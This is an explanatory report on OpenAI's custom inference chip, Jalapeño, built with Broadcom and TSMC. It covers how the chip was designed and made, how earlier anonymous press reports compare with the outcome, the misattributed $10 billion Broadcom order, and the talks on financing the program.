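# OpenAI's custom AI chip program and its next-generation chip in September 2026

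## What OpenAI's chip program is and how an AI chip gets made

Together with the chip company Broadcom, OpenAI designs its own processors for running AI models. In September 2026 the program had one working chip, Jalapeño, which the two companies had unveiled in June and engineers were still testing. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), posted on 25 August, described a second generation ("Gen 2") as "deep in development" and a third as "taking shape". It also gave the company's plan to put the first Jalapeño systems to work by the end of the year. On 9 September Harrison Kim, the general manager of OpenAI Korea, told a press conference in Seoul about "joint production and research" with Samsung Electronics on next-generation chips. Kim did not elaborate and Samsung would not confirm it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI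 says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026). It was therefore unclear which chip Kim meant, and whether Samsung would manufacture the processor, supply memory for it, or do something else.

### What the chip does

An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Jalapeño are both accelerators. Nvidia's GPUs are sold on the open market, while a custom chip (an ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit) is built for one customer's purpose and is not. Google and Amazon already have custom chips, but these have not displaced Nvidia. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts GPUs at roughly 80% of accelerator revenue and cites a projection that Nvidia alone will hold 70–75% of the market through the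 decade.

OpenAI designed Jalapeño for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Each request has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens (word fragments) in parallel, so the speed of its arithmetic is usually the limit. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory again. It does very little arithmetic on each byte it reads, so memory bandwidth limits its speed and its multipliers are idle much of the time.

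Engineers describe this with the "roofline" model, in which a chip's best achievable rate is the smaller of two numbers: its peak arithmetic rate, and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations it performs per byte fetched. For example, a chip that can perform 10,000 trillion operations and fetch 10 trillion bytes a second needs 1,000 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Decoding for a single user takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and a weight commonly occupies two bytes, so the chip performs about one operation per byte and runs at about a thousandth of its peak. Serving many users in a batch raises this rate because the chip can fetch the weights once for all of them.

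It does not help with the key-value (KV) cache, though, because each conversation has its own. The cache is a stored record of the text so far, which the model reads at every step, and it grows with the length of the conversation. For Llama 3 70B, an open model whose weights take up 140 gigabytes, Patel and Singh calculate that one user's cache reaches 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens.

This is why high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is important. It consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor in the same package. One stack of HBM4, the version in Jalapeño, can hold up to 16 dies and deliver about two trillion bytes a second, according to Google researchers Ma and Patterson (2026) in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. HBM is expensive and getting more so. They found that its price per gigabyte rose 35% between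 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DDR4 memory fell to about half its 2022 price by 2025, before the price of all memory jumped in 2026. The International Energy Agency, which Patel and Singh cite, expects the HBM shortage that began in 2025 to last at least until the end of 2027. Samsung is one of the few companies that make HBM, which is part of why Kim's remark is hard to interpret.

### Why a company would pay for its own chip

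In February 2025, industry sources told Reuters that one version of a chip for an ambitious program could cost $500 million (The Edge Malaysia, *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*). The same Reuters report, quoted in ETCentric's *OpenAI In-House Chip Could Be Ready for Testing This Year*, said the necessary software and peripherals could double that. This up-front cost is the same however many chips a company makes, so $1 billion comes to $10,000 per chip over 100,000 chips and $1,000 per chip over a million. The case for a custom chip therefore depends on making many of them, and on the work staying similar enough that the chip still suits it. OpenAI clearly has the volume. Its work is less certain to stay similar because model designs keep changing, so OpenAI made Jalapeño flexible enough to run other developers' models as well as its own.

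A custom chip could bring OpenAI several gains in return for that cost. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, told the podcaster Ben Lorica that OpenAI started the project to lower the cost of inference (Lorica, 2026, *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip*). In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) attribute part of the saving to replacing Nvidia's high margins with Broadcom's, which are lower but still high. They add that cost cannot be the only factor, because Microsoft and Meta have worked on their own accelerators for longer and achieved less.

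OpenAI also wants to depend less on Nvidia. It had relied almost exclusively on Nvidia for both training and inference until it recently added chips from the startup Cerebras, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told Axios that a company should not rely on a third party's GPU for something so central, though his company sells the alternative. Even with its own chip, OpenAI needs factory capacity and memory that Nvidia also needs. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Jalapeño, makes Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, on the same generation of process, and both chips use HBM4 memory. OpenAI also plans to keep deploying Nvidia's accelerators widely, for both inference and training.

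### Why companies count in gigawatts

The remaining motive is electricity. Shan and colleagues report that data-center power currently limits OpenAI, rather than budget or floor space. A company can buy more accelerators much faster than it can get a bigger grid connection, which is why some operators now build gas turbines on site. With a fixed power supply, a chip that produces 1.5 times as many tokens per joule lets the same data center produce 1.5 times as many tokens.

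Companies now state their plans in gigawatts (billions of watts), including OpenAI's aim of running 10 gigawatts of its custom chips by 2029. The unit is useful because power is the scarce input and a data center keeps its power supply through several generations of chips. But a figure in gigawatts doesn't specify the number of chips or the amount of computing. Jalapeño has a rated power of 700 watts, the most it is specified to draw. Shan and colleagues estimate that a rack of 128 Jalapeños draws about 130 kilowatts, or about 160 with the neighboring rack of ordinary processors that feeds it. The larger figure comes to 1.25 kilowatts per chip, nearly twice the chip's rating, even without cooling for the building, so dividing a gigawatt by 700 watts gives far too many chips.

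### From architecture to volume production

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides chipmaking into thirteen stages, though in practice the stages overlap and engineers return to earlier ones. In the first stage, architecture, engineers decide what blocks the chip will have, how much memory each gets and how data will travel between them, and they simulate the alternatives. OpenAI's own team did this for Jalapeño and had a concept in late 2024, according to the timeline the company showed at Hot Chips, an annual engineering conference (ServeTheHome, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

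The next step is logic design, in which engineers write code, known as RTL (register transfer level), that specifies what happens to the data on each tick of the chip's clock. In a typical large chip, only 20–30% of the logic is original, and the rest consists of licensed blocks for standard jobs such as connecting to memory. Verification, which checks that the design does what it should, can take up to 70% of the whole effort. The team then freezes the RTL, which OpenAI did in 2025. Before the chip exists, software engineers run the frozen or nearly frozen design slowly on emulators and write their code against it.

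Physical implementation turns the logic design into a chip layout. Software translates the RTL into a network of logic gates, gives each gate a position and routes the wires between them. Engineers then check the layout's timing, its power delivery and its compliance with thousands of manufacturing rules. The company that does this work for a customer is called the implementation partner, and for Jalapeño it is Broadcom. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited Broadcom with the "silicon implementation" and the networking technology. Axios similarly reported that OpenAI did the core design and that Broadcom's contributions included connectivity.

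Tape-out is when a chip's designer sends the finished layout to the foundry, a company that manufactures chips other companies design. The foundry turns the layout into masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip. One set of masks for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars. Shan and colleagues date Jalapeño's tape-out to November 2025.

OpenAI says its chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, a figure that appears in much of the coverage. SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months, starting from the middle of 2024. The figures differ because they have different starting points. According to ServeTheHome, the nine months run from the first RTL, so they leave out the architecture work and the hiring of the team. Nine months from first RTL to tape-out is still very fast.

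Wong and colleagues estimate that the foundry needs roughly 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out to produce the first silicon. Customers can pay to shorten the wait. TSMC makes Jalapeño's main die on N3P, one of its 3-nanometer processes. Labels like "3 nm" name a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology, and no longer measure any particular part of the chip. Advanced packaging then joins the bare die to its memory stacks on a shared base. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The memory stacks come from an outside supplier, which Shan and colleagues infer is "likely" Samsung.

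The next step is bring-up, when engineers switch on the first chips, look for faults and work around what they can in software. By June, OpenAI had samples running AI models in the lab at the speed and power intended for production. The first version of a chip is called A0, and Wong and colleagues note that it rarely goes into production. Each revision is called a "stepping". A change of number (A0 to A1) usually means a small repair to the wiring layers, while a change of letter (A0 to B0) sends the design back through verification and layout and usually requires a full set of new masks. B0 is still a revision of the same chip, not a new generation. OpenAI ran its published August tests on A0 chips while B0 was already in the factory, so the chip that reaches data centers will probably differ somewhat from the one tested.

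Qualification tests whether chips will survive years of use. Manufacturers run them hot, typically for 72 to 168 hours, to expose the ones that would have failed early. In late August OpenAI was still working on production qualification. Meanwhile Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, turns chips into boards, racks and complete systems, which are connected by Broadcom's switches. The last step is the volume ramp, in which the foundry raises output and works to improve yield, the share of chips that are usable. Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño's ramp to stretch across 2027, which is consistent with a first deployment in 2026 if that deployment is small.

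### Why a design cannot simply move to another foundry

If Samsung were to make an OpenAI processor, it could not simply reuse the files that Broadcom sent to TSMC. Physical implementation depends on a process design kit, a package of rules, models and ready-made parts that a foundry issues to its customers under strict secrecy. Its design rules describe "a particular process at a given foundry", according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Process Design Kit*. The kit specifies how close two wires may run and how quickly a signal crosses a gate. It also includes a library of standard cells, the pre-drawn gates from which engineers assemble the chip. The library for an advanced node contains tens of thousands of these cells.

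The catalogs differ in, for example, how many threshold voltages they offer, which are settings that trade a transistor's speed against the power it leaks. TSMC's modern processes offer six or more, while Intel's first 18A process offered four, so a layout that uses all six has no direct equivalent on 18A's four. Wong and colleagues identify the change of cell library as the step that causes the most rework when a company ports a design. The company can keep the architecture and most of the RTL, but it has to redo gate selection, placement, wiring, timing and the final checks, and it needs versions of the licensed blocks for the new process. It then needs new masks, another first silicon and another round of bring-up and qualification.

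Tesla has gone through this with its AI5 processor, which it is having made at both TSMC and Samsung. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that the two versions would differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently" (Tom's Hardware, *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung and TSMC*). The Samsung version needed its own tape-out, on a 2-nanometer process, and apparently reached it several months after the TSMC version (Tom's Hardware, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*). A customer can therefore have a second source, or second manufacturer for the same part, but it pays for much of the engineering twice. Changing foundries is cheapest at the start of a new generation, when the physical design starts from scratch anyway.

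### What kinds of evidence there are

Outsiders know about OpenAI's program from several kinds of evidence, and each has a typical weakness.

- Anonymous reports came first, and readers cannot check who was talking or whether the plan later changed.
- Company announcements are on the record, but their dates and volumes are intentions, published by companies with customers and investors to impress.
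- Engineering disclosures such as the Hot Chips talk are specific enough for specialists to pick apart, though the engineers choose what to show.
- The laboratory tests measured real chips, but early ones, on workloads that are easier than production traffic, and OpenAI supplied the numbers even where SemiAnalysis watched the runs.
- Production estimates rest on analysts' contacts and models, most of which sit behind a paywall.
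- Kim's press-conference remark is a single sentence from a regional manager, with no chip, process or date attached.
- Supply commitments, such as the letters of intent that Samsung and SK Hynix signed in 2025 for memory, show what the parties hoped to trade and may bind nobody to deliver it.

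## What unnamed sources reported before the program was public, 2023 to 2025

Until OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership in October 2025, nearly everything outsiders knew about the chip that became Jalapeño came from unnamed sources. They correctly identified the partner and the foundry a year before the announcement, but the dates they gave were too early. Some also said OpenAI had placed a $10 billion order that actually came from Anthropic, a rival AI company.

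### Buying a chip company or building factories

The first substantial account was Reuters' *ChatGPT-owner OpenAI is exploring making its own AI chips* (October 2023). People familiar with OpenAI's plans said the company had been discussing ways around the shortage of AI chips since at least 2022. The options were to build its own chips, work more closely with Nvidia and other chipmakers, or buy from more suppliers. OpenAI had gone as far as due diligence on a possible acquisition target that Reuters could not identify, but it had not decided whether to make a chip.

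OpenAI was interested in making its own chips because ChatGPT was expensive to run. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Reuters that each query cost roughly 4 cents. Rasgon calculated that if ChatGPT grew to a tenth of the scale of Google search, it would initially need about $48.1 billion worth of GPUs, and about $16 billion worth of chips a year to keep running.

According to The Decoder, reports surfaced in January 2024 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also planning a worldwide network of chip factories, with TSMC among the potential partners. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI reportedly builds custom AI chips as it embraces AMD* describes a plan for about a dozen factories, which established foundries such as TSMC and Samsung would operate. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called Altman's proposals "too aggressive" and worried about how fully the factories would be used.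 A chip factory costs almost as much to own when idle as when busy, so a dozen would lose a lot of money if demand for AI chips fell short.

By October 2024 OpenAI had dropped its plans for chip factories "for now" because of the cost and time involved, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024). In a Bloomberg story published the same day, a source said OpenAI might keep researching factories but had realized that working with partners was quicker, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI to design “inference AI” chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (2024).

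### A team of 20, then 40

OpenAI hired people for the program before it had a chip design. Richard Ho had helped run Google's program for its custom accelerator, the TPU, and then led chip engineering at the startup Lightmatter, according to Data Center Dynamics. He had joined OpenAI by early 2024. That summer, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI was talking to Broadcom about a chip. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's chip ambitions had so far amounted to "a lot of talking", but that this had changed.

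Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI was working with Broadcom on a chip for inference. OpenAI's own team had about 20 people, led by engineers who had built TPUs, including Ho and Thomas Norrie. Through Broadcom, OpenAI had secured capacity at TSMC to make the chip in 2026, though the sources warned that the date could change. OpenAI had not yet decided which other parts of the design to develop and which to acquire.

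Bloomberg's two sources described a less settled project, saying OpenAI had been planning a custom chip for around a year but was still in early discussions with Broadcom and TSMC. OpenAI's timeline, which dates the chip's concept to late 2024, supports Bloomberg's account. If OpenAI had reserved capacity at TSMC by October, it did so for a chip whose architecture its engineers were still working out.

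Reuters reported in February 2025, in an article carried by The Edge Malaysia, that OpenAI's chip team had doubled to 40 people in a few months, though OpenAI would have to hire hundreds more engineers to match the programs at Google or Amazon. OpenAI would finish the design "in the next few months" and send it to TSMC, which would make the chip with its 3-nanometer technology. If the tape-out went smoothly, OpenAI could test the chip later in 2025 and mass-produce it in 2026. The sources also said that OpenAI saw the chip as a way to get better terms from its other suppliers, and that it would deploy the chip on a limited scale at first.

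The report was confusing about the chip's purpose. It described a "training-focused" chip that could both train and run models, but that OpenAI would use mainly to run them. Other outlets repeated only the training description. TechNode (2025) wrote of a "training-focused AI chip" that would tape out in the first half of the year, and Data Center Dynamics called it a "custom AI training chip" that was already in the tape-out phase. People who read only those summaries would have expected a different kind of chip, and an earlier one, than people who read the original report.

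In the autumn of 2025, multiple people told the Financial Times that the chip would ship in 2026, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI links up with Broadcom to produce its own AI chips* (2025), which republished the story. Later that autumn, The Information reported that the project had "hit snags", according to a summary in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI might be building its own chip*. The Information reported that OpenAI wanted more computing power sooner than Broadcom could deliver it, and that the chip's target rollout had slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third at the earliest.

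### How the reports compare with the finished chip

The last row of the table gives the outcome. Its first-use entry comes from Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), which reported that OpenAI expected to have a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place by the end of 2026.

| Report | Partner and foundry | Process | Purpose | Tape-out | First use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
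| Reuters, October 2023 | None chosen | Not given | Not given | Not given | Several years away: right |
| Reuters, October 2024 | Broadcom and TSMC: right | Not given | Inference: right | Not given | Manufacture in 2026: right |
| Reuters in The Edge Malaysia, February 2025 | Broadcom and TSMC: right | 3 nm: right | "Training-focused", but mainly for inference: half right | Within a few months: too early | Possible tests in 2025: too early |
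| Financial Times in Ars Technica, September 2025 | Broadcom: right | Not given | Not given | Not given | Shipping in 2026: right if OpenAI keeps to its plan |
| The Information in Tom's Hardware, autumn 2025 | Broadcom and TSMC: right | Not given | Inference: right | Not given | Third quarter of 2026 at the earliest: right, but the plan slipped further |
| Outcome | Broadcom and TSMC | N3P, a 3 nm process | Inference | November 2025 | Limited number planned by the end of 2026 |

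The second column is less impressive than it looks, because someone with no sources would probably have guessed Broadcom, the largest designer of custom chips, and TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer. The team's size, the 3-nanometer process and the focus on inference were harder to guess, so they are better evidence that Reuters was talking to people who knew the project.

The least accurate prediction in the table is the tape-out date. In February 2025 the sources expected OpenAI to finish the design within a few months, but it took nine. OpenAI says it went from the first RTL code to tape-out in nine months, so its engineers began writing that code in about February, the month Reuters reported that the design was nearly final. Perhaps the sources were repeating an unrealistic internal schedule. They may also have been describing an earlier design that OpenAI then replaced, which would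 help explain why the chip was described as "training-focused", but nobody has reported such a change.

### The $10 billion order

The clearest error concerns an order that Broadcom disclosed on 4 September 2025. According to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Broadcom's Hock Tan told analysts that the company had been working with several "prospects on their own AI accelerators". One of them had placed production orders and become Broadcom's fourth customer for XPUs, its term for custom accelerators. He said Broadcom had "secured over $10 billion of orders of AI racks based on our XPUs".

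Tan did not name the customer. When Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked what sort of company it was, Tan said only that all seven of Broadcom's customers and prospects develop large language models. Moore also asked about delivery, and Tan said it would start and end in Broadcom's fiscal 2026 third quarter, which runs from about May to early August.

Within a day, the press had identified the customer as OpenAI. People familiar with the matter "confirmed" this to the Financial Times, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips*, while OpenAI and Broadcom declined to comment. Sources told The Wall Street Journal the same thing, according to Jacobs's *Broadcom to build custom chips for OpenAI in $10 billion deal*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI widely thought to be Broadcom's mystery $10 billion custom AI processor* built on the identification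 and suggested that the order could amount to several million processors. At three million, $10 billion comes to about $3,300 per processor, including racks and networking, which seems very low.

Broadcom began to correct the story on 13 October, when it announced its agreement with OpenAI. Charlie Kawwas, the president of Broadcom's chip division, appeared on CNBC with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Kawwas said he would welcome a $10 billion purchase order from Brockman, but "he hasn't given me that PO yet" (Invezz, 2025). CNBC took this as a denial, in a story available as Newsio's *Broadcom’s chip president says mystery $10 billion customer isn’t OpenAI* (2025). The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* pointed out that Kawwas had not quite answered the question, and admitted that the site had, "like everyone else", assumed OpenAI was the customer.

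On 11 December, Tan identified the mystery customer as Anthropic. Broadcom had received "a $10 billion order to sell the latest TPU ironwood racks to Anthropic", according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), and Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion worth. Ironwood is a generation of Google's TPU, so Anthropic was buying a Google chip rather than one of its own design.

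Tan's wording in September contributed to the mistake. He placed the buyer among companies working on "their own" accelerators, and OpenAI was the only prospect whose work with Broadcom had been in the news for a year. The February report made the guess seem even more plausible. If OpenAI had taped out its chip in the first half of 2025, as many readers believed, that summer would have been about the right time for a production order.

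The idea of $10 billion of racks in a single quarter was doubtful even then, because Reuters' sources had said in February that OpenAI would deploy its first chip on a limited scale. The chip actually taped out in November 2025, too late to fill that many racks by the following August, and OpenAI was still running samples in its lab in June 2026.

It is less clear why the newspapers' sources were wrong, since the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal both cited people and did not present the name as a guess. OpenAI and Broadcom were working on a deal, which they announced less than six weeks later. The sources may well have known about it and assumed that Tan was referring to it. The fact that both newspapers gave the same name is weak evidence against this, because they could have relied on the same people, or on different people who made the same assumption.

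On the December call, Tan announced a fifth XPU customer, with a $1 billion order for delivery in late 2026. Analysts immediately asked whether it was OpenAI, and Tan refused to say, as CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* also reported. The order's size and delivery date fit Jalapeño much better than the first order's did. But OpenAI had also seemed to fit in September, so the match does not confirm that OpenAI was the fifth customer.

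### "Titan" and the A16 process

The name "Titan" for OpenAI's chip apparently first appeared in print on 5 September 2025, in a Next Platform article by Timothy Prickett Morgan about the $10 billion Broadcom deal. The headline said the deal was for OpenAI's "Titan" XPU, but the deal turned out to be Anthropic's. In October the same site called the name "rumored" and added, "We don't know anything about the Titan chip."

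Other articles left out this caution. TechRadar's *Nvidia's biggest customers are lining up to take it down using ASICs* cited The Next Platform and described an OpenAI inference processor "known as Titan". According to TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly to Deploy Custom AI Chip on TSMC N3 by End-2026*, Taiwan's Commercial Times reported, probably in January 2026, that OpenAI would launch Titan on TSMC's N3 process by the end of the year and follow it with a Titan 2 on A16. A16 is a more advanced TSMC process, with a new way of delivering power through the back of the chip.

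Much of what the Commercial Times reported about the first chip was correct but already public. Reuters had reported the 3-nanometer process eleven months earlier, and OpenAI and Broadcom had already announced that deployment would start in the second half of 2026. Those correct details therefore do not show that the newspaper had a source inside the project. OpenAI unveiled the chip as Jalapeño. "Titan" could have been an internal code name or a name made up by someone outside the company.

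The A16 claim predates the name and goes back to a 2024 report in another Taiwanese newspaper, the United Daily News. Outlets that repeated the report disagreed about what it contained. According to heise online's *Apple and OpenAI to become TSMC's first A16 customers*, OpenAI would start with a 3-nanometer chip, move to A16 for the next one, and had already reserved capacity for it. Data Center Dynamics wrote that OpenAI had planned to use N5, an older process, but had switched to A16. Jalapeño fits heise online's account and contradicts Data Center Dynamics's. TSMC told the United Daily News that it does not comment on market rumors.

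Even the better version had mistakes. It described chips for training, and it gave a development role to Marvell, a Broadcom competitor that OpenAI's account of Jalapeño does not mention. It also said OpenAI was reserving A16 capacity for a second chip in a year when the first was at most a concept. OpenAI may well have discussed A16 with TSMC then, but any choice of process for the second chip would have been very provisional.

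The later reports add little support. The Commercial Times expected work on Titan 2 to begin in the second half of 2026. A syndicated article by TokenRing (2026), dated 20 January, said OpenAI was "already deep into the design phase" of the same chip, with A16 production by 2027. In August 2026, OpenAI described Gen 2 as "deep in development", which makes the Commercial Times' start date very unlikely. TokenRing's version fits better, but it relied on unnamed "sources" and did not explain how they knew. A16 remains a reasonable guess for Gen 2 because it is a natural next step for a TSMC customer, but the evidence for it is weak.

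### Reading anonymous reports about Gen 2

A handful of reports about one chip cannot give a reliable error rate, but they suggest which details to believe. The sources were most accurate about decisions that OpenAI had already made and that many people needed to know about. The choice of foundry for Gen 2 should by now be such a decision, because the physical design depends on it. A new report that named the foundry and process, from an outlet with a record like Reuters', would therefore deserve much more weight than the 2024 A16 story.

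Leaked dates deserve less trust. The first chip taped out about half a year later than the February report implied, and its deployment slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the end of the year. A leaked date for Gen 2 is best read as the earliest likely date, particularly if the chip has not yet taped out.

Repetition is almost no evidence for a claim until the reader has found the original report. Dozens of articles about Titan 2 using A16 may be based on reports in two Taiwanese newspapers, and the second may have taken the claim from the first.

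The $10 billion order is the most useful precedent for the talk about Samsung. In 2025 reporters knew that Broadcom had an unnamed customer and that OpenAI wanted chips, and they connected the two. Samsung wants customers for its foundry, but it also sells memory, and the Commercial Times report about Titan linked Samsung to OpenAI through a possible 2-nanometer chip for earbuds. A source could therefore correctly say that Samsung is making "a chip for OpenAI" without knowing anything about Gen 2.

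## What OpenAI and its partners agreed and announced

On 13 October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators, but they had not settled how OpenAI would pay for them. Over the following year, the companies unveiled the first chip and named more partners, while reporters learned of financing talks with Microsoft, private lenders and a SoftBank subsidiary. In early December 2026, the press was still reporting negotiations, and neither company appears to have announced financing for the chips.

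### The agreement of October 2025

Under the plan, OpenAI would design the accelerators and the systems around them, and develop and deploy them with Broadcom (OpenAI, 2025). Broadcom's Ethernet equipment would link the accelerators within a system ("scale-up") and connect the systems across the data center ("scale-out"). Broadcom aimed to start deploying racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029, in both OpenAI's facilities and partners' data centers. According to Tom's Hardware, the two companies had worked together for more than 18 months by the time of the announcement, which puts the start in about April 2024, a little before the first press reports of talks.

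OpenAI said it had "long-standing agreements" with Broadcom on developing and supplying the accelerators, but the companies had signed only a "term sheet" for the racks. A term sheet records the main points of a deal before lawyers write the full contract, and most of its provisions are usually not binding. The companies did not say whether any part of this one was binding.

The development and supply agreements were probably binding. OpenAI's law firm, Morrison Foerster, advertises its work on them and credits a team led by technology transactions partner Justin Haan. But a supply agreement can set out how a customer orders chips without obliging it to order any. OpenAI and Broadcom disclosed no price, payment schedule or minimum volume, so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI would owe if it took one gigawatt instead of ten. Charlie Kawwas said that day that he did not yet have a $10 billion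 purchase order from Greg Brockman, which suggests that the 10 gigawatts were a goal rather than an order.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had estimated that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, and that Nvidia's products can account for more than half of this, according to Reuters (2025). Ten such data centers would cost $500 billion to $600 billion, although custom chips should bring that down. OpenAI said the Broadcom deal had no investment or stock component, unlike its agreements with Nvidia and AMD, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. Gadjo Sevilla, an analyst at eMarketer, told Reuters that OpenAI would probably need a mixture of funding rounds, pre-orders, credit and support from Microsoft.

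### The unveiling of June 2026

OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled the Jalapeño chip on 24 June 2026. Broadcom's Hock Tan and Kawwas delivered it to Sam Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI published a picture of the companies' leaders displaying it. Lab samples were already running models including GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark.

OpenAI wrote that early testing showed performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art", but it published no measurements that day and did not name the chip used for comparison. It promised a technical report in the coming months. Shilov (2026) remarked in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that the companies had disclosed few details.

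OpenAI's announcement was inconsistent about what the chip had reached in nine months. In the summary, OpenAI wrote that the chip had gone "from design to production in nine months", but further down it gave the end point as tape-out. Those milestones are far apart, since OpenAI was still testing samples seven months after tape-out.

OpenAI promised an initial deployment by the end of 2026 and deployment "at gigawatt scale" over multiple generations. The second promise does not commit OpenAI to a gigawatt of Jalapeños, because later chips could supply most of the total.

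The companies said that Broadcom implements the chip and supplies the networking, including its Tomahawk switch chips, while Celestica handles the boards, racks and complete systems. It is unclear whether Celestica's contract is with OpenAI or with Broadcom, which was to deploy the racks under the October plan.

OpenAI did not name TSMC in either announcement. TSMC's direct customer is probably Broadcom, through which OpenAI had reportedly secured its manufacturing capacity.

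Microsoft's name appeared only in a quotation from Tan, who spoke of "gigawatt scale data centers with Microsoft and other partners beginning in 2026". He described Microsoft as a partner in deployment but did not say that it would buy chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in a podcast that the company would also benefit from OpenAI's chip work, which it planned to use to inform its own (Nusca, 2025, *Microsoft will use OpenAI custom chip effort to inform its own*).

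### How the promises changed

The two announcements were eight months apart, and the second was vaguer about quantities and dates.

| Subject | October 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deployment | Second half of 2026 | By the end of 2026 | Moved to the end of the original window |
| Total capacity | 10 gigawatts | "Gigawatt scale", over multiple generations | No total given |
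| Completion | End of 2029 | "Expanding in the years ahead" | No date given |
| Purpose | AI accelerators, with no particular workload | Inference | Narrowed, at least for the first chip |
| Location | OpenAI's facilities and partners' data centers | Data-center partners, including Microsoft | OpenAI's own facilities not mentioned |
| Performance | No specific claim | Better performance per watt, with a report to follow | New promise |

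As of June, OpenAI had not missed its start date, which was in the second half of the year. But "initial deployment" is a loose term that a single rack would satisfy. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Jalapeño rack and its companion rack together use 160 kilowatts, so reaching 10 gigawatts would take about 62,500 pairs, excluding power for cooling.

The missing total is harder to interpret. The June text does not confirm the 10-gigawatt target or the 2029 deadline, but a company can leave a figure out of a product launch without abandoning it, and press reports in May still gave 10 gigawatts as the target.

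Two months later, OpenAI published the performance results it had promised. In August it also described Gen 2 and Gen 3, so work on several generations was apparently under way.

These joint announcements are good evidence of who the partners are, because Broadcom, a listed company, put its name to both. They also set deadlines that outsiders can check. But OpenAI and Broadcom gave no figures for orders or deliveries, so the announcements are poor evidence of either.

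### The report that Microsoft would buy 40 percent

In May 2026, Anissa Gardizy reported in The Information (*OpenAI’s AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag*) that Broadcom wanted Microsoft to buy about 40% of the chips. Gardizy also wrote that when the companies announced their partnership, they had not worked out how OpenAI would pay for it.

The main source was an April memo in which an OpenAI executive told colleagues that Broadcom would finance the first phase only if Microsoft agreed to buy roughly 40% of the chips, according to passages quoted in Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag*. Microsoft would install the chips in its own data centers and rent them back to OpenAI. The first phase amounted to 1.3 gigawatts and about $18 billion, according to Stocktwits' *AVGO Stock Drops After Financing Deal With OpenAI For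 Custom Chips Hits*, so Microsoft's share would have been about half a gigawatt and $7 billion.

Broadcom's condition makes sense as a way to limit its risk. If Broadcom paid for manufacturing and memory before the chips earned anything, it would depend on OpenAI, which was losing money, for repayment. It might also struggle to sell chips designed for OpenAI to anyone else. Microsoft's credit is among the best in the world, and a person involved in the talks told The Information that a commitment from Microsoft would give Broadcom confidence that it would get its money back.

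OpenAI's finances had already complicated SoftBank's plan to borrow against its OpenAI shares, according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*. SoftBank reportedly had to cut the planned loan from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders could not reliably value a private company.

In an internal message, apparently the same memo, OpenAI executive Sachin Katti called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" and a long-term drag. Microsoft would presumably want a profit on the rent, which would reduce the savings OpenAI hoped for from designing its own chip. Katti wrote that OpenAI was going ahead for the strategic benefits and that the arrangement would apply only to the first chip.

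Some of the coverage made the condition sound stricter than it was. The Decoder's headline said Broadcom was refusing to build the chip, and Stocktwits wrote that the deal could not go through unless Microsoft bought at least 40%. In the passages Newsquawk quoted, the condition applied to Broadcom's financing, and if Microsoft refused, that would "change the financing terms for the project". OpenAI could then have looked for another lender or buyer.

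The memo is better evidence than most leaks because it records what an OpenAI executive told colleagues at the time, but it is still one side's account of a negotiation. It cannot show that Microsoft agreed to buy anything. The Decoder wrote that Microsoft had not yet agreed, and Microsoft does not seem to have responded publicly since. Tan's mention of Microsoft in June is equally consistent with a purchase or an ordinary hosting arrangement.

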